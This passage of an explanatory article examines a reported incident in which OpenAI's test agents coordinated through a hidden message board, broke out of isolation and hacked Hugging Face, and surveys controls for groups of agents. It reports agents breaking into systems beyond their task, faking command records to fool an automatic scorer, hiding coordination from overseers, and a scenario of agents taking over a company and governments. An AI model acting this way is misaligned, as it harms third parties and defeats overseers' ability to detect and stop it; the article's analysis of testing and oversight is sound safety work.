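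In her scenario, another jump of this size would lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks leading models will probably be capable of this within six months of the incident report. The group would draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company gave more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of later models' development, and eventually seize power from governments that had come to depend on those models.

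"More than halfway" is a judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It is also based on two points in time, and the next jump may be smaller than the last.

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found faults in training. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software was rewarded for breaking into the place where the original was stored and copying it. OpenAI reports that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the test when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

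Several outsiders also blame the way companies train and run models, though not all find that explanation reassuring. Newport blames companies for connecting such agents to powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised, and argues that most other AI systems don't raise this concern. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that models pursue their goals by any available means unless they have learned not to. He adds that competing companies have little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the testing was normal but that models are now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

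Cotra could accept nearly all of this. Bad training and weak isolation explain what happened in July, and she expects much more capable models soon. The disagreement is mainly about what happens next.

Whether a group becomes dangerous depends largely on whether its agents' goals persist. The July agents' goal was to pass a test, and an agent with only that goal has no reason to plan for next year. Cotra's scenario needs a group that pursues the same goal for months and recruits newer models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests how training might produce such a goal. An AI that learns to succeed at its tasks might also develop the goal of getting whatever makes it more successful in general, and that goal would not end with the task. So far, the board provides evidence that agents can pass on work to successors that already have the same problem, but not that they can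 pass on a goal to agents without that problem.

The two sides also differ on how much it matters that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. The company could switch them off there, and by July 25 it had stopped running the research model. To survive a shutdown, a group would need computers elsewhere that could run a large model, and few are available. But the group in Cotra's scenario never has to leave, because the company keeps supplying it with computers without knowing what they are for. Cutting agents off from the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not remove a group hidden in the company's own systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

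A company can only switch off a group of agents that it has noticed. On June 27, after a security alert, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. The company connected its agents with the attack 23 days later, after a public announcement by Hugging Face. Sources told Bloomberg that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

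OpenAI says the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. If so, faster detection mostly requires switching on existing tools. Cotra worries that future groups will hide better. Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked the record of some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs. A monitor that relied on the faked transcripts would have missed what the agents actually did.

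## How groups of agents can be tested and limited

A monitor can detect a dangerous group only once it has started to form. To find out beforehand how a thousand agents will behave, a company has to test them together, because some failures, such as price fixing, cannot occur with one agent.

A group test also has to vary the conditions, including

- the number of agents, since Tanaka's groups of eight chose "Dog" or "Cat" largely by luck while his groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat",
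- whether they can communicate, since only a comparison with the same number of separate agents reveals the effect of linking,
- what they share, since Anthropic's job queue failed because its capacity was limited,
- which models they run, since Anthropic's rival programmers usually made peace with one model and locked each other out with another, and
- how long they run.

A tester who watched OpenAI's agents for only the first day would have seen little more than a request for a missing file. The agents left their first note on May 12, had used the package service to reach the internet by May 26, and gained administrator access to the service on June 26.

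Three settings for each of these five conditions would give 243 combinations, and ten runs of each would make 2,430 tests. Companies will have to choose the combinations closest to what they plan to launch, plus a few worse ones.

### What developers have published

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results on hacking tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka call this a significant gap, although the tasks differ. OpenAI also didn't report the number of trials or a margin of error for the smaller groups, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the results for 4 and 16 agents was due to chance.

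Those results measure how well a team does its assigned work, not whether it would misbehave. Anthropic's experiments on collusion and sabotage come closer to measuring misbehavior, and in April 2026 Microsoft Research described tests of a network of more than a hundred agents. But these studies kept the number of agents fixed, so they could not show whether a population would grow. Guan and colleagues let a population grow in their worm experiment, but they always started with one agent. To detect a critical population size, they would have needed to vary the starting number.

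### Raising the numbers in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, in which a company increases the number of agents gradually and measures their hacking ability at each size. The company uses the results to estimate the critical population size and keeps its deployments below that size.

The company would have to repeat this for every new generation of models. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the threshold is about 463 agents. If a better model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the threshold would fall to about 90 under the same formula. A company that had safely run 300 of the old agents could not assume that 300 new ones would be safe.

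Small increases in the number of agents are safer, but testers learn less from them. Going from 16 agents to 32 in the original example raises the success rate from 10% to only 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 3,300 attempts at each size. Going straight from 16 to 1,024 agents raises the rate to 22%, a difference they could detect with about 140 attempts at each size. But that step would take the population past the threshold before anyone had measured where it was.

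Testers could save effort by fitting a curve to the results for small groups and extending it to larger ones, but many curves fit the same few points. The table uses three of Crawley and Tanaka's assumptions about how a group's useful work changes with its size. Under each assumption, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time.

| Agents | Work grows with numbers | Work levels off | Crowding reduces work |
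|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 16 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 23% | 9% |

The population needs a success rate of 20% to hold steady, so at 10,000 agents it would shrink if crowding reduced its work and grow otherwise. No realistic test of up to 16 agents could show which would happen. Crawley and Tanaka likewise warn against extending their own fits to OpenAI's results.

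A limit on deployments is also a rough safeguard, because it counts agents that would never take part in an attack. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July joined the message board. The limit is therefore cautious for a company's own agents, but it does not count other people's agents that might be recruited.

### Testing whether a population could grow

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In ecological red teaming, Crawley and Tanaka's other proposal, testers investigate whether a population of agents could increase its numbers. They need to know how the chance of a successful break-in changes with group size, how many more agents the captured computers could run, and how quickly defenders would shut down unauthorised agents.

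Researchers can reasonably measure break-ins on an isolated network of dummy computers, but such a network gives a poor measure of how many agents would be lost, because that depends on how alert real defenders are and how well the agents hide. The estimated threshold could therefore be badly wrong even if the hacking results were accurate.

The tests are dangerous too. The July attack began in a safety test, and a test of population growth would put many such agents together and give them a reason to spread. Testing each step separately would be safer. For instance, one group could break into a dummy computer, and another could install a model on a computer that testers had already given it access to. But as with RepliBench, success at separate steps would not show whether agents could complete them all in a row.

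Crawley and Tanaka accept that testing large groups on hard tasks is expensive, though the cost may rise more slowly than the number of agents. They estimate from fitted curves that 16 agents produce about 4.5 times as much text as one agent on the hacking test for which OpenAI published results, and about 7.4 times as much on difficult web searches. Extending these curves to 10,000 agents would be as unreliable as extending the curves for success.

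Investigators also have to work out what the agents did. In July the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios, which was too many for the outside investigators to read without help.

### Keeping agents apart

Agents that cannot exchange messages cannot divide up an attack or pass on what they learn, but OpenAI found it hard to keep its agents apart. They built their first message board using login details it had given them for fetching software packages, so they did not have to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI then removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, but agents had a new board within three days.

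Agents can also share information through public websites. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* reports that OpenAI's agents posted some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German programming site with open editing. They used it to exchange answers to test questions and tips for getting around restrictions.

Anything that one agent can change and another can read is a possible channel for communication. Giving each agent its own copy of the files it needs would close many of these channels, though this has drawbacks. It would not prevent harm that agents can cause without communicating, such as the flooding of Anthropic's job queue. Companies also want many of their agents to work in teams, and those agents can only be separated from other teams, not from each other.

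### Budgets and the right to start new agents

A company can limit how much computing each agent uses and how many new agents it may start. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a strict enough limit prevents growth however good the agents are at hacking. If budgets run out after ten rounds on average, the population loses about 10% of its agents each round. If 100 agents can start at most ten new ones per round, the population cannot grow even if every attempt succeeds.

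The evidence for such limits is mostly indirect. The July agents could not launch copies of themselves, so nothing replaced those that stopped on July 12. In Zhang and colleagues' overload test, Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 copies over ten trials, and a limit of two per trial would have allowed at most 20.

These limits work only on computers the company controls. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could steal the keys customers use to pay for AI services, or install a freely available model on somebody else's machine. Criminals already hijack computers in a similar way to mine cryptocurrency. An agent's project can also continue after a budget ends its run, as PHASEONE10841's handover to a successor showed.

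### Mixing models

Using several different models makes it less likely that all the agents will make the same mistake. How much this helps depends on how closely the models' errors are related. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.5 between copies of one model and 0.2 between different models. By the same reasoning as in Kish's formula, the average of a thousand answers is then worth

- 2.0 independent opinions if all the agents run one model,
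- 2.9 if they are split evenly between two models, and
- 3.8 if they are split evenly between five.

No number of models would raise this above five.

Using different models in a group is most useful where independent judgement matters, as when one agent checks another's work. It does not automatically make the group safer. The group may include a model that picks up harmful ideas easily, and it may be better at attacks because its members miss different things. Nobody has shown that mixing models would stop a group from organising an attack.

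### Identity and responsibility

An identity system gives each agent a name that others can verify and links the agent to a responsible person or company. If an agent attacked a website, the site's owner would know whom to call, and the company could switch off the right agents. OpenAI's shared login had the opposite effect. The July agents began signing their messages for a similar reason.

Verified identities do little good if agents can steal them. On July 10 an agent found 14 login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Anyone who traced an action taken with one of those tokens would have found an innocent user. Verifying each agent's identity also does not reveal what a group is planning, since each member's task may look harmless.

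Who can enforce identities depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a single organisation runs all the agents and can impose its own rules. In the second, several organisations share a platform and must agree on the rules. The third is the open internet, where there is no central authority and controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

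### Markets for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues think human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. They propose a more ambitious arrangement, in which such agents would trade with each other in "sandbox economies", markets wholly or partly closed off from the outside world. Market rules, audits and reputations would govern what the agents could do.

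Prices could prevent some harms that no agent intends. The agents in Anthropic's job queue made 2.4 million requests in one run because requests were free. At one cent each, those requests would have cost $24,000, and an agent with a small budget would probably have looked for another way.

But agents can also undermine a market. Anthropic's competing sellers fixed prices once they had a private channel, so a sandbox economy would need something like a competition authority. It would also need reliable containment, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be inside a sandbox but traded favours and information outside the approved channels. These are serious problems for the proposal, which is a design for institutions and has not been tested.

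### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to SecurityWeek. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe several changes that bear directly on groups:

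- Staff will get tools to stop all agents of one type, or all agents working on one task, at the same time.
- Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers for an emergency response.
- Training will teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.
- Training will also reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

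The company is also putting high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation and has extended automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, by contrast, staff saw the message board and let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from that attack to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. It accepts that future incidents may look different.

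Ajeya Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's training changes address her concern more directly than its more secure test environments do, but the company hasn't yet shown how well those changes work in large groups of agents. OpenAI promises more evaluations of how agents interact, but its plan doesn't specify group sizes.

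### The European Commission's inquiries

Cotra also wants the same rules to apply to every company. The European Union's AI Act already sets some, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and could interview companies' staff during investigations.

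By then the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

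On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this was still its position on December 6.

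OpenAI has also filed an incident report about the German wiki. The law requires such reports without undue delay, but the Commission would not say when it received this one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the attacks, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested. Some lawyers think the exemption applies, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters for groups of agents because nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model, so rules that applied only to released products would not have covered most of them.
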